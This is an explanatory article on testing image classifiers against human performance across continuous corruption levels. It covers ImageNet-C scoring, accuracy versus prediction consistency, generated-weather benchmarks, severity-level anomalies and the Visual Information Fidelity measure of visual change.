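# Testing image classifiers against human performance over continuous corruption levels

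## What corruption robustness is and why people are the yardstick

Corruption robustness is the ability of an image classifier to keep recognising what a picture shows after blur, noise, frost or other damage. An image classifier is a program that assigns an image a label, such as "goldfish" or "school bus", from a fixed list. Researchers usually measure its robustness by damaging test photographs and counting how many the program still labels correctly. This method doesn't determine how much damage to apply or what score to expect, and several research groups have tried to settle both by showing the same kinds of pictures to people.

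The photographs mostly come from ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the standard version was built. The team collected photographs from Flickr and other search engines, and human workers sorted them into 1,000 object categories. Each image has exactly one official label. No category contains another, but some are very specific, including over a hundred breeds of dog. The 2012 edition holds about 1.4 million images, including the 50,000 in the validation set that researchers use for testing.

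A corruption function is software that takes a photograph *x* and a number *c*, the corruption parameter, and returns a damaged photograph *x′*. For a blur, *c* might be the blur radius. For frost, the software lays ice crystals over the picture. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) show an ImageNet photograph with three amounts of added frost. They grade each version by its visual change, which runs from 0 (no loss of visual quality) to 1 (all visual information lost). The three versions score 0.005, 0.71 and 0.96. A test that used only those pictures would give no information about performance between 0.005 and 0.71.

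### Ordinary damage and hostile damage

Much of the research on robustness concerns a different threat. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly, and very carefully, to fool one particular classifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, separate the two ideas formally. Write *f* for the classifier and *y* for the correct label. Corruption robustness is then an average over a set of corruptions *T*:

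average over *T* of P( *f*(*T*(*x*)) = *y* )

Adversarial robustness is a minimum over every small pattern *δ* that an attacker could add to the image, where *b* caps the pattern's size:

minimum over ‖*δ*‖ < *b* of P( *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *y* )

Frost is not chosen to exploit a classifier's weak spot, so average performance is the natural measure for it. Frost can also cover most of a picture, a much larger change than an adversarial test limited to faint changes would include.

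Someone has to choose the weights for an average over corruptions. Ideally, the weights would match how often each type of corruption occurs in the world. Hendrycks and Dietterich weight their corruption types equally. Shen and colleagues spread the weight evenly over visual change from 0 to 1, and they note that a tester might give heavy snow more weight for a network that will be used in the Arctic.

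A network can become more robust to small everyday changes in an image without becoming robust to adversarial attacks. Attackers had already found ways around Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defence against adversarial examples, when Hendrycks and Dietterich tested it on changes such as slight noise, blur and shifts in brightness. On a reduced version of ImageNet, it made a network change its answer 41% less often.

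### Accuracy and prediction consistency

There are two ways to score a classifier on damaged images. Accuracy is the share of damaged images that get the correct label. Prediction consistency is the share that get the same label as their undamaged originals, right or wrong. If a classifier calls a cat a dog both before and after frost is added to the image, the frosted image counts toward consistency but not accuracy. The reverse is true if it calls the clean cat a dog and the frosted cat a cat.

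Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, work through a small example with ResNet50, a widely used neural network. They take three photographs and brighten each one twice, mildly and then strongly. The network labels one of the three originals and two of the six brightened copies correctly, so its accuracy is one third before and after. But it gives only five of the six copies the same label as their original, and the exception is a strongly brightened copy. A tester who looked only at accuracy would have missed that change.

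The ranking of models can also depend on whether they are compared on accuracy or consistency. Shen and colleagues found that under Gaussian noise (random speckle like that seen in low light), Tian_DeiT-B had higher average accuracy than Singh_ConvNeXt-L-ConvStem but lower average consistency.

Consistency needs no labels because it compares the classifier only with itself. A tester can classify any photograph before and after corrupting it and check whether the answer changed. This is useful after deployment, when nobody is there to provide correct labels. It also avoids the problems with ImageNet's labels. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the whole validation set and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. A third of the images show objects from several categories, and 3.8% show nothing from any ImageNet category. Any benchmark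 that reuses these images and labels has the same errors, which affect some models' scores more than others. With the new labels, which accept any valid answer, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on clean photographs rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while that of EVA-02, a specialised vision network, hardly changed from 91.3%.

Consistency doesn't measure whether answers are correct, so a program that answered "dog" to every picture would score 100%. It can also penalize correct answers when a photograph contains several objects. A classifier that switches from "desk" to "computer mouse" when noise is added may be right both times and still count as inconsistent. It makes sense to report both accuracy and consistency.

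### How ImageNet-C works

ImageNet-C is the benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich built to standardise this kind of test. They took the ImageNet validation images and applied 15 types of corruption in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

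Each type comes at five severity levels, which are preset values of the corruption parameter. That makes 75 damaged versions of every photograph, or 3.75 million images. Where possible, the corruption also varies within a level, so each image gets its own fog cloud. The images are saved as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has a little compression damage.

The benchmark is meant to measure how well a network handles corruptions it was not trained on. Researchers may therefore train a network on ImageNet and any other data, but they should not train it on the test corruptions, and should declare it if they do. For tuning, they can use four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) that do not count towards the score.

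Raw error rates are hard to compare across corruptions because fog usually hides an object more than a change of brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of a baseline model. They chose AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. If *E*₁ to *E*₅ are a classifier's error rates at the five levels of one corruption, and *A*₁ to *A*₅ are AlexNet's, then

corruption error = (*E*₁ + *E*₂ + *E*₃ + *E*₄ + *E*₅) / (*A*₁ + *A*₂ + *A*₃ + *A*₄ + *A*₅)

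The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over all 15 corruptions, and researchers normally give it as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. On frost, ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 75, so it makes three quarters as many mistakes as AlexNet.

A second score, the relative mCE, first subtracts each network's error on clean images, so it measures how much corruption adds to that error. The two scores can give very different results.

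| Network | Error on clean images (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNet-50 has a clearly better mCE than AlexNet but a slightly worse relative mCE, because most of its advantage is already present on clean images. DenseNet-121 makes more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean images but fewer on corrupted ones.

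### Why people are the reference

Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline could replace AlexNet. That is true for ranking networks on a single corruption, since dividing every score by the same number doesn't change their order. But a baseline model is much less useful for judging whether a score is good enough. An error rate twenty points below AlexNet's could still be far too high for a car. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, object that a reference model only replaces one arbitrary standard with another, because the resulting scale reflects the quirks of that model's design.

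People are a less arbitrary choice, most obviously because the machine is taking over their job. Hu and colleagues start with driving, where a vision system replaces the driver's eyes, and cite crashes in which Tesla cars misclassified emergency vehicles. Their rule is that a change to a picture that does not affect a person's decision about it should not affect the machine's either. They show eight altered photographs of cars that people recognise easily, and ResNet50 misclassifies three of them.

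Human vision also shows that this kind of robustness is possible. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) notes that people can recognise objects through the confetti at a carnival parade even if they have never been in a shower of confetti before. Networks of the time could not generalise in this way. One network trained on salt-and-pepper noise dropped to chance on uniform noise, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to people.

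Some corrupted images are too distorted for anyone to recognise. ImageNet-C's creators describe its severity levels as running "from negligible to pulverizing", and an error on a pulverised image may not be the classifier's fault. A raw error rate counts such errors together with real failures. Xu and colleagues reanalysed human answers under 65 conditions, each a single distortion at a single strength, with 16 categories to choose from. People did better than chance in 54 conditions. In the other 11, their answers were statistically indistinguishable from chance, so it would make little sense to penalise a classifier for doing no better.

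Still, an image that people cannot recognize may contain enough information for a model to classify it. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) built six deliberately strange distortions and trained a large network on them to see how much usable signal was left. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on images broken into bent vertical lines, and from 24.6% to 67.4% on images covered with stickers. They suspect that the network used cues people do not use. Human performance is therefore best treated as what one can fairly expect of a machine that replaces a person, not as an upper limit, and a good comparison has to allow for a model scoring higher than people.

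### From fixed levels to a continuous range

The method developed over about seven years. In 2018 Geirhos and colleagues compared people with three networks under twelve kinds of degradation, using 82,880 laboratory trials and 16 everyday categories instead of ImageNet's 1,000. ImageNet-C followed in 2019 and gave the field a common set of damaged images, but without human answers. In 2022 Hu and colleagues turned answers from about 2,000 people into software-checkable requirements for spotting cars. Shen and colleagues extended this in 2024 to the full range of visual change, with 14 corruptions and 7,718 participants, and published the work at a computer vision conference in 2025. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to add realistic snow and other changes in gradual steps. It records the failure point, the smallest strength at which a model first mislabels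 a given image, but its strength scale is a generator setting with no tie to human perception.

### The steps of an evaluation

An evaluation against people over the continuous range goes roughly in this order:

1. Pick the recognition task and the kinds of damage the system is likely to meet, and check whether the preset levels of an existing benchmark already cover the range that matters.
2. Choose a scale for the damage that follows what people see. Shen and colleagues use visual change.
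3. Draw photographs at random, draw a parameter value for each from the whole permitted range, apply the corruption and compute the visual change of every pair. Then look for gaps in the range.
4. Show a sample of the damaged images to people for a fraction of a second and have them choose from a short list of categories. Collect answers on the undamaged originals too, but never show one person the same photograph twice.
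5. Run the classifier on the test images and translate its answers into the same short list.
6. Group the answers by visual change, work out accuracy and consistency in each group, and fit one curve for people and one for the model. The area under each curve is its average performance over the range, and the gaps between the curves show where either side leads.
7. Find the amount of visual change at which human performance first drops detectably, and require the classifier to hold steady up to that point.
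8. Read the scores next to the curves, because two models with the same average can fail at very different amounts of damage.

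## Deciding whether a few fixed strengths are enough

A test at five preset strengths gives five points on a classifier's performance curve, the plot of its accuracy or consistency against the amount of damage to the image. Such a test can mislead if the levels leave part of the range untested, if the average depends on which levels were chosen, if two classifiers' curves cross, or if a higher level does less harm than a lower one. A continuous test takes more work to build, so it makes sense to check first whether any of these problems is likely to matter.

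### Gaps, averages and crossing curves

Suppose a classifier scores 90% with frost at strength 0.3 and 40% at strength 0.6. Its accuracy may fall steadily between the two, or stay at 90% until 0.55 and then drop sharply. Testing at only two strengths can't show which happens, and it gives even less information about accuracy above 0.6.

*AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested three programs that look for missing people in drone photographs. The photographs were darkened by 1.60, 2.94 and 4.47 stops, where each stop halves the light. At 4.47 stops, which the paper compares to dim dusk, all three programs found nobody. A rescue team has only those three levels from which to judge how dark is too dark. ImageNet-C also has gaps between its corruption strengths, and Shen and colleagues found that these gaps affect how some models rank.

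Averaging over levels is a separate problem, because ImageNet-C gives its five levels equal weight however they are spaced. The levels can be unevenly spaced even across the wide range that Hendrycks and Dietterich argue makes the benchmark comprehensive.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Two classifiers face damage of strength *v*, from 0 to 1:

A(*v*) = 0.90 up to *v* = 0.5, then 0.90 − 1.6(*v* − 0.5)

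B(*v*) = 0.88 − 0.4*v*

So A holds steady over the first half of the range and then falls to 0.10, while B declines slowly throughout. A benchmark with levels from 0.5 to 0.9 gives these accuracies:

| Strength | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

B scores two points higher. Over the whole range, the average is the area under the curve. For A, that is 0.5 × 0.90 for the flat half plus 0.5 × 0.50 for the falling half, or 0.70. For B, it is 0.88 − 0.20, or 0.68, which puts A two points ahead.

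The benchmark's result was wrong because all its levels lay in the half of the range where A's performance falls. Five levels are enough here if they span the whole range. Levels at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 would give 0.71 for A and 0.68 for B, which is almost exactly right.

Better spacing would fix the average but wouldn't settle which classifier to use, because the curves cross at about 0.68. If a camera's images never have damage above 0.4, A is the better choice, averaging 0.90 against B's 0.80, but for damage between 0.8 and 1, B averages 0.52 against A's 0.26. When one curve lies above the other everywhere, the same classifier wins at any set of levels, though the margin can still vary.

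Researchers who study adversarial attacks ran into this problem earlier, because they often reported how well a classifier resisted attacks of one chosen size. Göpfert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed plotting robustness against attack size instead. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) applied the idea to five classifiers of small photographs. Three single-size measures ranked the five differently because the classifiers' curves crossed several times. Plotting a curve still requires choosing how to measure the size of a change, and Göpfert investigated how that choice can affect the results.

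Two models' curves can also cross under ordinary noise. Shen and colleagues found that, under uniform noise, Tian_DeiT-B beat the smaller Tian_DeiT-S up to a visual change of about 0.8, then dropped far below it.

### CNS-Bench: snow and paint in gradual steps

Noise is easy to increase gradually, but it is much harder to gradually add snow to the ground or turn a photograph into a painting. Dünkel and colleagues built CNS-Bench for changes of this sort using Stable Diffusion 2.0, which generates a picture from a text description by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. The benchmark's 14 kinds of change are eight styles (cartoon, plush toy, pencil sketch, painting, sculpture, graffiti, video game and tattoo) and six types of heavy weather (snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm).

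Asking the generator for "a fox in heavy snow" gives no control over the amount of snow, and it may change the rest of the scene too. The team therefore used LoRA adapters, which are small sets of numbers that one adds to a network's existing weights. They trained each adapter to capture the difference between a plain description, such as "fox", and the same description with the change added. If *θ* stands for the generator's original weights, the adjusted weights are

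*θ*\* = *θ* + *s* × *θ*(LoRA)

The scale *s* varies continuously. At 0 the picture is unchanged, and higher values should add more snow. To keep the fox in roughly the same place and pose, the team used the adapter only for the last 75% of the generator's steps. They trained a separate adapter for every combination of 100 ImageNet categories and 14 changes, 1,400 in total, which took about 2,000 GPU hours.

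Generated pictures also differ from ImageNet photographs even without added snow. Adjusting the generator's text input to reduce this difference raised ResNet-50's accuracy on unchanged pictures from 68% to 74%.

A strong adapter can destroy the object in a picture. If a saxophone no longer looks like a saxophone, counting the classifier's answer as a mistake would be unfair. The team therefore wrote four automatic checks. Two compare the picture with a text description, and two compare it with the unchanged version. A picture is discarded if at least two checks flag it. On hand-labelled pictures, this filter caught 88% of those that had lost their category and wrongly discarded 12% of the good ones. A simpler filter that compared pictures only with text caught 90% but wrongly discarded 36%. Many of the pictures it discarded were good but difficult to classify, so it made ResNet-50 look more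 robust than it was.

The team generated 420,000 pictures and kept 192,168. People checked a random sample of 300 and judged that three no longer showed the right category.

Dünkel and colleagues then tested more than 40 classifiers. On painting style, the ranking of the models changed with the strength. ViT, a standard vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a set of patches), did better than the other architectures at a low strength and worse at high ones. On cartoon style, the ranking stayed the same. The ranking also changed across seven levels of ImageNet-C's contrast corruption, so the effect isn't limited to generated images.

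Some curves cross even after averaging over all 14 changes. ConvNeXt-Base is a modern convolutional network, and CLIP ViT-L/14 is a model that OpenAI trained on captioned images:

| Scale | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

ConvNeXt-Base has the better average, but CLIP is ahead at the strongest setting. CLIP may have had an advantage, because the filter uses CLIP itself to check whether a picture still matches its category.

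For an overall comparison, the team used a score like the relative mCE, where AlexNet gets 1 and lower is better. Among models of similar size with the same training data, VMamba, from a newer family called state-space models, scored 0.574. DeiT3 scored 0.610, ConvNeXt 0.686, ResNet-152 0.790 and ViT 0.926. DeiT3 is also a vision transformer, so the large gap between it and ViT comes mostly from training. Pre-training also lowered ViT's score, to 0.636 with DINO, a method that used unlabelled ImageNet pictures, and to 0.722 with a larger labelled dataset.

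### Failure points

With a slider, one can also find a classifier's failure point for each picture, which Dünkel and colleagues define as follows:

failure point = the smallest *s* at which *f*(*X*(*s*)) ≠ *c*

Here *X*(*s*) is the picture at scale *s*, *f* is the classifier and *c* is the correct category. The definition uses only the first mistake, so the failure point stays the same even if the classifier is correct again at a higher scale. Counting the failure points at each scale gives a histogram for each model and kind of change.

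Failures build up gradually as the snow scale rises, but under cartoon style most of them occur near scale 1.5. The team suggests this may be because ImageNet has a "comic book" category, and a classifier may switch to that label once a picture looks enough like a drawing. Under painting style, DeiT3 fails gradually, while ConvNeXt's failures rise sharply at scale 1.5. This difference matters for safety because an abrupt failure gives little warning, and an average over scales would not reveal it.

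Although the sliders are continuous, the released dataset has only six scales, from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5, with 32,028 pictures at each. A failure point of 1.5 therefore means that the classifier was right at 1.0 and wrong at 1.5, and the true threshold could be anywhere in between.

The slider's numbers are also only a rough guide to what people see. Viewers could clearly identify the change in 24% of pictures at scale 1.0, 49% at 1.5, 76% at 2.0 and 84% at 2.5. A sudden failure at 1.5 may therefore be partly due to a sudden change in the pictures. A CLIP-based measure of how strongly each picture showed the intended change rose in only 73% of cases when the slider moved up by 0.5.

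It is not clear how well the results carry over to real weather. The team trained a ResNet-50 on photographs of ten kinds of object and tested it on generated snow, rain and fog. Its accuracy stayed near 95% up to scale 1.5 and then began to fall, most of all in fog. On real photographs of the same kinds of object in bad weather, it scored between 62.5% and 70.3%. The team attributes the difference to other problems in the photographs, such as poor image quality. But the generated weather may also have been too easy, and the comparison includes too few real photographs of fog (24) to tell.

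### When a higher level does less harm

Benchmarks with preset levels usually assume that each level is harder than the one below. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tests this assumption on vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. It applies 42 corruptions at low, mid and high severity, plus seven changes without levels, such as flipping the picture upside down, for a total of 133 settings. The main results cover nine models on 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which mostly depend on seeing the picture, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which need more specialist knowledge and reasoning.

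For each model and corruption, they calculated how many points of accuracy the model lost at each level. They counted a violation if

loss at low > loss at mid, or loss at mid > loss at high

The violation rate was 30.2% on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro. The rank correlation between level and loss, which is 1 if the loss always rises with the level and 0 if there is no relation, averaged 0.71 on MMBench and 0.34 on MMMU-Pro.

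These rates are below the 83% (five in six) expected if the three losses came in random order, so the levels are informative, even on MMMU-Pro. Many of the violations may be tiny. At low severity on MMBench, 304 of the 378 combinations of model and corruption lowered accuracy by one point or less, and a single question is worth 0.12 points. Saxena and colleagues argue that the violations reflect true model behaviour because they fixed the random part of each corruption. Fixing it guarantees the same result on a rerun, but a different sample of questions could still reverse a very small difference. Their definition of a violation excludes ties, but the caption of their results table seems to include them.

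The MMMU-Pro figure is especially hard to interpret. Removing the pictures lowered the models' scores by an average of 11.9 points, compared with 46.7 on MMBench. If a model hardly uses the picture, there is little reason to expect its accuracy to track how badly the picture is corrupted.

Glass blur, which imitates the view through frosted glass, is a much clearer case. It did the most harm at its lowest level:

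| Accuracy lost on MMBench (points) | Low | Mid | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (three models) | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| InternVL3.5 (three models) | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Gemma 3 (one model) | 10.7 | 8.2 | 5.5 |

Saxena and colleagues suggest that these models are sensitive to glass blur because they process images in patches, and the blur disturbs the structure inside each patch. That might explain why glass blur is harmful, but not why more of it is less harmful. The only glass blur setting they list is the amount of smoothing, which rises from 0.5 to 1.3, but glass blur software normally shuffles neighbouring pixels as well. If the shuffling stayed the same, extra smoothing could have blended the scrambled pixels together and made the picture easier to read. In that case the labels "low" and "high" would be wrong, and it would be reasonable for the models to do better at "high". Saxena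 and colleagues didn't test this, or measure how well people recognised the same pictures.

Severity levels are even less comparable between corruptions. For the Qwen models, low-severity glass blur lowered scores by 7.0 points, while high-severity JPEG compression lowered them by only 0.3. A rule that a model must be "safe up to mid severity" would therefore be much stricter for some corruptions than for others.

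Designers can at least make their levels checkable. Vinaykumar and Kamasani choose a measurable property for each of eight corruptions, such as contrast for smoke or average brightness for low light, and require it to rise or fall consistently across the three levels. All eight pass, but the check uses the average over 20 photographs, so individual photographs may not follow the pattern. For the ninth corruption, rain, they found no suitable property and relied on the software settings.

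This check doesn't ensure that two corruptions are equally hard. At the highest level, smoke and dust left almost the same contrast (0.0475 and 0.0489), but in one set of photographs, the detection program YOLOv11 found 39% of the people through smoke and only 6% through dust.

The same level can also mean different things in different datasets. Vinaykumar and Kamasani set the length of their motion blur in proportion to image size. At the highest level, the blur was 100 pixels long in one dataset and 16 in the other, although most people were roughly similar in pixel size in both. Hasan and Peng (2026) avoid this in *CrowdCC*, a benchmark for programs that count people in crowds, by tying the blur length to the typical distance between neighbouring heads. They too warn that two different corruptions at the same level may not be equally hard.

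### When fixed levels are enough

Fixed levels make results easier to compare and repeat. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a shared dataset partly to stop researchers from picking favourable results or changing the criteria for success. When everyone uses the same pictures, readers can compare scores from different papers directly. Vinaykumar and Kamasani fix every random choice in their software, so anyone with the original photographs can recreate the same test images. Their evaluation runs on one ordinary graphics card. A continuous test can be just as repeatable, but only if its makers publish the images or the random choices behind them.

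Fixed levels also take less work to prepare, because nobody has to measure the damage in each image, and they give precise results at the strengths they cover. With 50,000 images at one level and an accuracy near 60%, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points. Spreading the same images over 40 narrow bands of damage leaves 1,250 images in each band and raises the standard error for each to about 1.4 points. Fitting a smooth curve through the bands recovers some of that precision.

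Preset strengths are a reasonable choice if there are many of them and they are spread evenly over the range that matters. ImageNet-CCC, a benchmark for models that adapt while in use, has 20 values per parameter instead of five. But Shen and colleagues point out that its makers did not check how well those values cover the visible range of damage.

A few levels can also be enough when the operating range is narrow and known. If a factory camera never loses more than one stop of light, testing at zero, half a stop and one stop will probably do, and results at four stops are irrelevant. This is much easier to judge when levels are given in physical units than when they are numbered from one to five.

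When choosing between models, the main question is whether their curves cross inside that range. A small trial can answer this by running each candidate on a few hundred pictures at about 20 strengths. If the plotted curves fall smoothly and stay clearly apart, a handful of strengths is enough to pick the right model. If they cross or drop suddenly, the whole range is worth testing.

Finding the corruption level at which a classifier falls behind people is more demanding than ranking models. Fixed levels can only narrow it down to the gap between two neighbouring levels, even if they rank every model correctly.

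## Choosing a scale of damage that reflects human vision

To find where a classifier does worse than people, a tester has to place every damaged image on a scale from intact to unusable. The corruption parameter, which the software already requires, is an unreliable scale because the same value can ruin one photograph and improve another.

Brightness is a simple example. A pixel's brightness is usually a number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Adding 100 to every pixel in a dark photograph turns a car at 60 on a road at 20 into a car at 160 on a road at 120. The difference is still 40, and the car is probably easier to see. In a bright photograph, the same change makes a car at 240 on a road at 200 vanish, because both reach the maximum of 255. Hu and colleagues therefore reject the parameter, here the amount added, as a measure of damage. They add that some corruptions have several parameters,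 and how much effect changing one has depends on the others.

Severity levels have the same weakness. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each ImageNet-C level moves a picture from its original. One measure was the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which falls as the average squared difference between pixels grows. For the brightness corruption, PSNR fell by 5.7 decibels between levels 1 and 2 but by only 1.4 between levels 4 and 5. A higher level sometimes even changes a picture less. By LPIPS, a distance computed with a neural network, elastic stretching moved pictures 0.42 from their originals at level 1 but only 0.21 at level 3.

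Pixel differences are also a poor measure of how damaged an image looks to people. In *Image Information and Visual Quality*, Sheikh and Bovik (2006) made three altered versions of one picture, all with about the same average squared pixel difference from the original. Stretching the contrast made the picture look better, while blur and JPEG compression made it look much worse. Their formula, Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), gives 1 to an exact copy and 0 to an image that has lost all the original's information. The contrast-stretched picture scored 1.10, the blurred one 0.07 and the compressed one 0.10.

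### The VIF calculation

VIF estimates how much information a viewer could get from the damaged image and divides it by how much the same viewer could get from the original. This requires models of photographs, damage and the viewer.

The calculation starts by splitting the photograph into subbands. Each subband holds detail of one size and orientation, such as fine vertical edges. It consists of numbers called wavelet coefficients, which are far from zero where the picture has strong detail of that kind and close to zero where it is smooth. In natural photographs most coefficients are near zero, a few are very large, and the large ones cluster together. A single bell curve fits this pattern badly, so Sheikh and Bovik write each coefficient as a product:

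*C* = *s* × *U*

Here *U* is a random number from a bell curve with variance 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). The multiplier *s* changes from place to place, and is large on tree bark and small in a clear sky. Once *s* is known for a place, the coefficient there follows a bell curve with variance *S* = *s*², so its information is easy to calculate.

Damage weakens the coefficient and adds noise to it:

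*D* = *g* × *C* + *V*

The gain *g* is below 1 for a blur, which shrinks fine detail, and above 1 for a contrast stretch. *V* is random noise with variance *N*. Both images are available, so the software can estimate the gain and the noise in a small window around each position:

*g* = cov(*C*, *D*) / var(*C*)

*N* = var(*D*) − *g* × cov(*C*, *D*)

The covariance, cov, measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. To check this model, Sheikh and Bovik created new images using only the estimated gain and noise. These looked about as bad as the real damaged images for blur, noise and moderate compression, but not for heavy JPEG compression.

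The viewer's eyes and brain add uncertainty, which the model simplifies to random noise with variance *n*. A person looking at the original receives *E* = *C* + noise, and a person looking at the damaged image receives *F* = *D* + noise. Without this noise, the formula would assign infinite information to an undamaged picture, so the ratio would be useless.

The last step uses mutual information, which measures how much observing one quantity reveals about another. It equals the uncertainty in the observation minus the part that comes from noise. The uncertainty of a bell curve with variance *v* is ½ log₂(2π*ev*) bits. What the viewer receives from the original has variance *S* + *n*, of which *n* is noise, so

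*I*(*C*; *E*) = ½ log₂(2π*e*(*S* + *n*)) − ½ log₂(2π*en*) = ½ log₂(1 + *S*/*n*)

What the viewer receives from the damaged image has variance *g*²*S* + *N* + *n*, of which *N* + *n* is noise, so

*I*(*C*; *F*) = ½ log₂(1 + *g*²*S*/(*N* + *n*))

For a single coefficient, VIF is the ratio of the two:

VIF = log(1 + *g*²*S*/(*N* + *n*)) / log(1 + *S*/*n*)

Sheikh and Bovik explain with an example why they use a ratio. If a damaged image still provides 2.0 bits per pixel and the original provided 2.1, the viewer has lost almost nothing. If the original provided 5.0, the loss is serious.

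### From VIF to visual change

Shen and colleagues define visual change as the share of information lost, with a floor at zero:

Δ*v* = max(0, 1 − VIF)

The table applies this to one coefficient, with viewer noise *n* = 2.

| Kind of change | Signal variance *S* | Gain *g* | Added noise *N* | VIF | Δ*v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Noise on strong detail | 100 | 1 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
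| Noise on faint detail | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Strong blur | 100 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Contrast stretch | 100 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.20 | 0 |

For noise on strong detail, the ratio is log(1 + 100/12) / log(1 + 100/2), which with natural logarithms is 2.23/3.93, or 0.57. The same noise does more harm to faint detail, a difference that a corruption parameter would not show.

A real photograph has a huge number of coefficients. VIF adds up the information from all of them before dividing:

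VIF = sum of *I*(*C*; *F*) / sum of *I*(*C*; *E*)

Places with more information therefore get more weight. If a picture had only the strong and the faint coefficient from the table, with the same noise added to both, its visual change would be 0.50, slightly below the plain average of 0.55. The full version also handles neighbouring coefficients together in three-by-three blocks, because they tend to be related.

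The table uses the default viewer noise from the software described in Lightning AI's *Visual Information Fidelity (VIF)*, which computes a simpler form of VIF directly on pixels. *Natural Scene Statistics and Visual Information Fidelity*, a tutorial by the person who wrote the VIF software that Shen and colleagues cite, gives 0.1 for the wavelet form. The two forms work on different numbers, so their noise settings aren't directly comparable. Within one form, though, the setting matters a lot. Lowering *n* from 2 to 0.1 would raise the visual change for noise on strong detail from 0.43 to 0.65.

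Sheikh and Bovik found that VIF predicted people's ratings well over a wide range of viewer noise. But they first fitted a curve that converts VIF to ratings, which can compensate for a shift in the raw VIF values. Visual change uses those raw values, so a threshold such as "Δ*v* up to 0.8" means little unless the tester also says which version of VIF produced it.

When Hu and colleagues introduced visual change (Δ*v*) in 2022, they included a test of whether people could see the change. They used the visual signal-to-noise ratio (VSNR), which is infinite when a change is invisible, and set Δ*v* to 0 in that case regardless of the VIF. The 2024 definition omits this test, so an invisible change can score slightly above 0. This probably matters only for nearly undamaged images.

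With the floor at zero, an enhanced picture counts as undamaged. *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (2025) describes a similar safeguard in VMAF-NEG, a widely used video quality score modified so that enhancement doesn't raise the result. The floor is reasonable for people, since better contrast rarely makes an object harder to recognise. A classifier might still misclassify the picture because the contrast is unfamiliar, and that mistake would appear at zero damage.

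### Which kinds of damage fit the scale

VIF compares two images position by position, so it works only if everything stays in place. People still recognise a dog at once in a photograph rotated by 20 degrees, but the detail at each position now has little to do with what was there before, so the estimated gain drops towards zero and Δ*v* rises towards 1. Shen and colleagues therefore limit the method to pixel-level damage and leave geometric changes to future research.

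Blur and random noise match the model almost exactly. Other pixel-level damage, such as frost, fits less well. Frost covers parts of the picture with ice crystals that have edges of their own, whereas the noise in the model has no pattern. Shen and colleagues consider all their corruptions well within VIF's scope, but the model's failure to imitate heavy JPEG compression suggests some caution about damage that looks unlike blur or noise.

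VIF can also miss changes in colour. Sheikh and Bovik calculated it from brightness alone, even though the people in their experiments rated colour pictures. Calculated this way, VIF would not change if a red car were turned green without altering its brightness.

### How closely VIF follows human judgement

The original evidence for VIF is strong. Sheikh and Bovik made 779 damaged images from 29 photographs, using white noise, blur, transmission errors and two kinds of compression. About 20 to 25 people rated each image on a scale from "Bad" to "Excellent". The rank correlation between ratings and scores was 0.95 for VIF, compared with 0.91 for structural similarity (SSIM), a leading alternative at the time, and 0.82 for PSNR.

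In that study, the curve from VIF to ratings used the logarithm of VIF, so equal steps in Δ*v* are not equal steps in perceived quality. The relation between VIF and ratings was similar for all five kinds of damage when quality was good or medium, but differed between them when quality was poor. Recognition usually starts to fail on poor images, so the scale is least reliable in the range that matters most for a comparison with people. Sheikh and Bovik suggest that people may lack a clear standard for judging very bad images, in which case the differences would come partly from the ratings.

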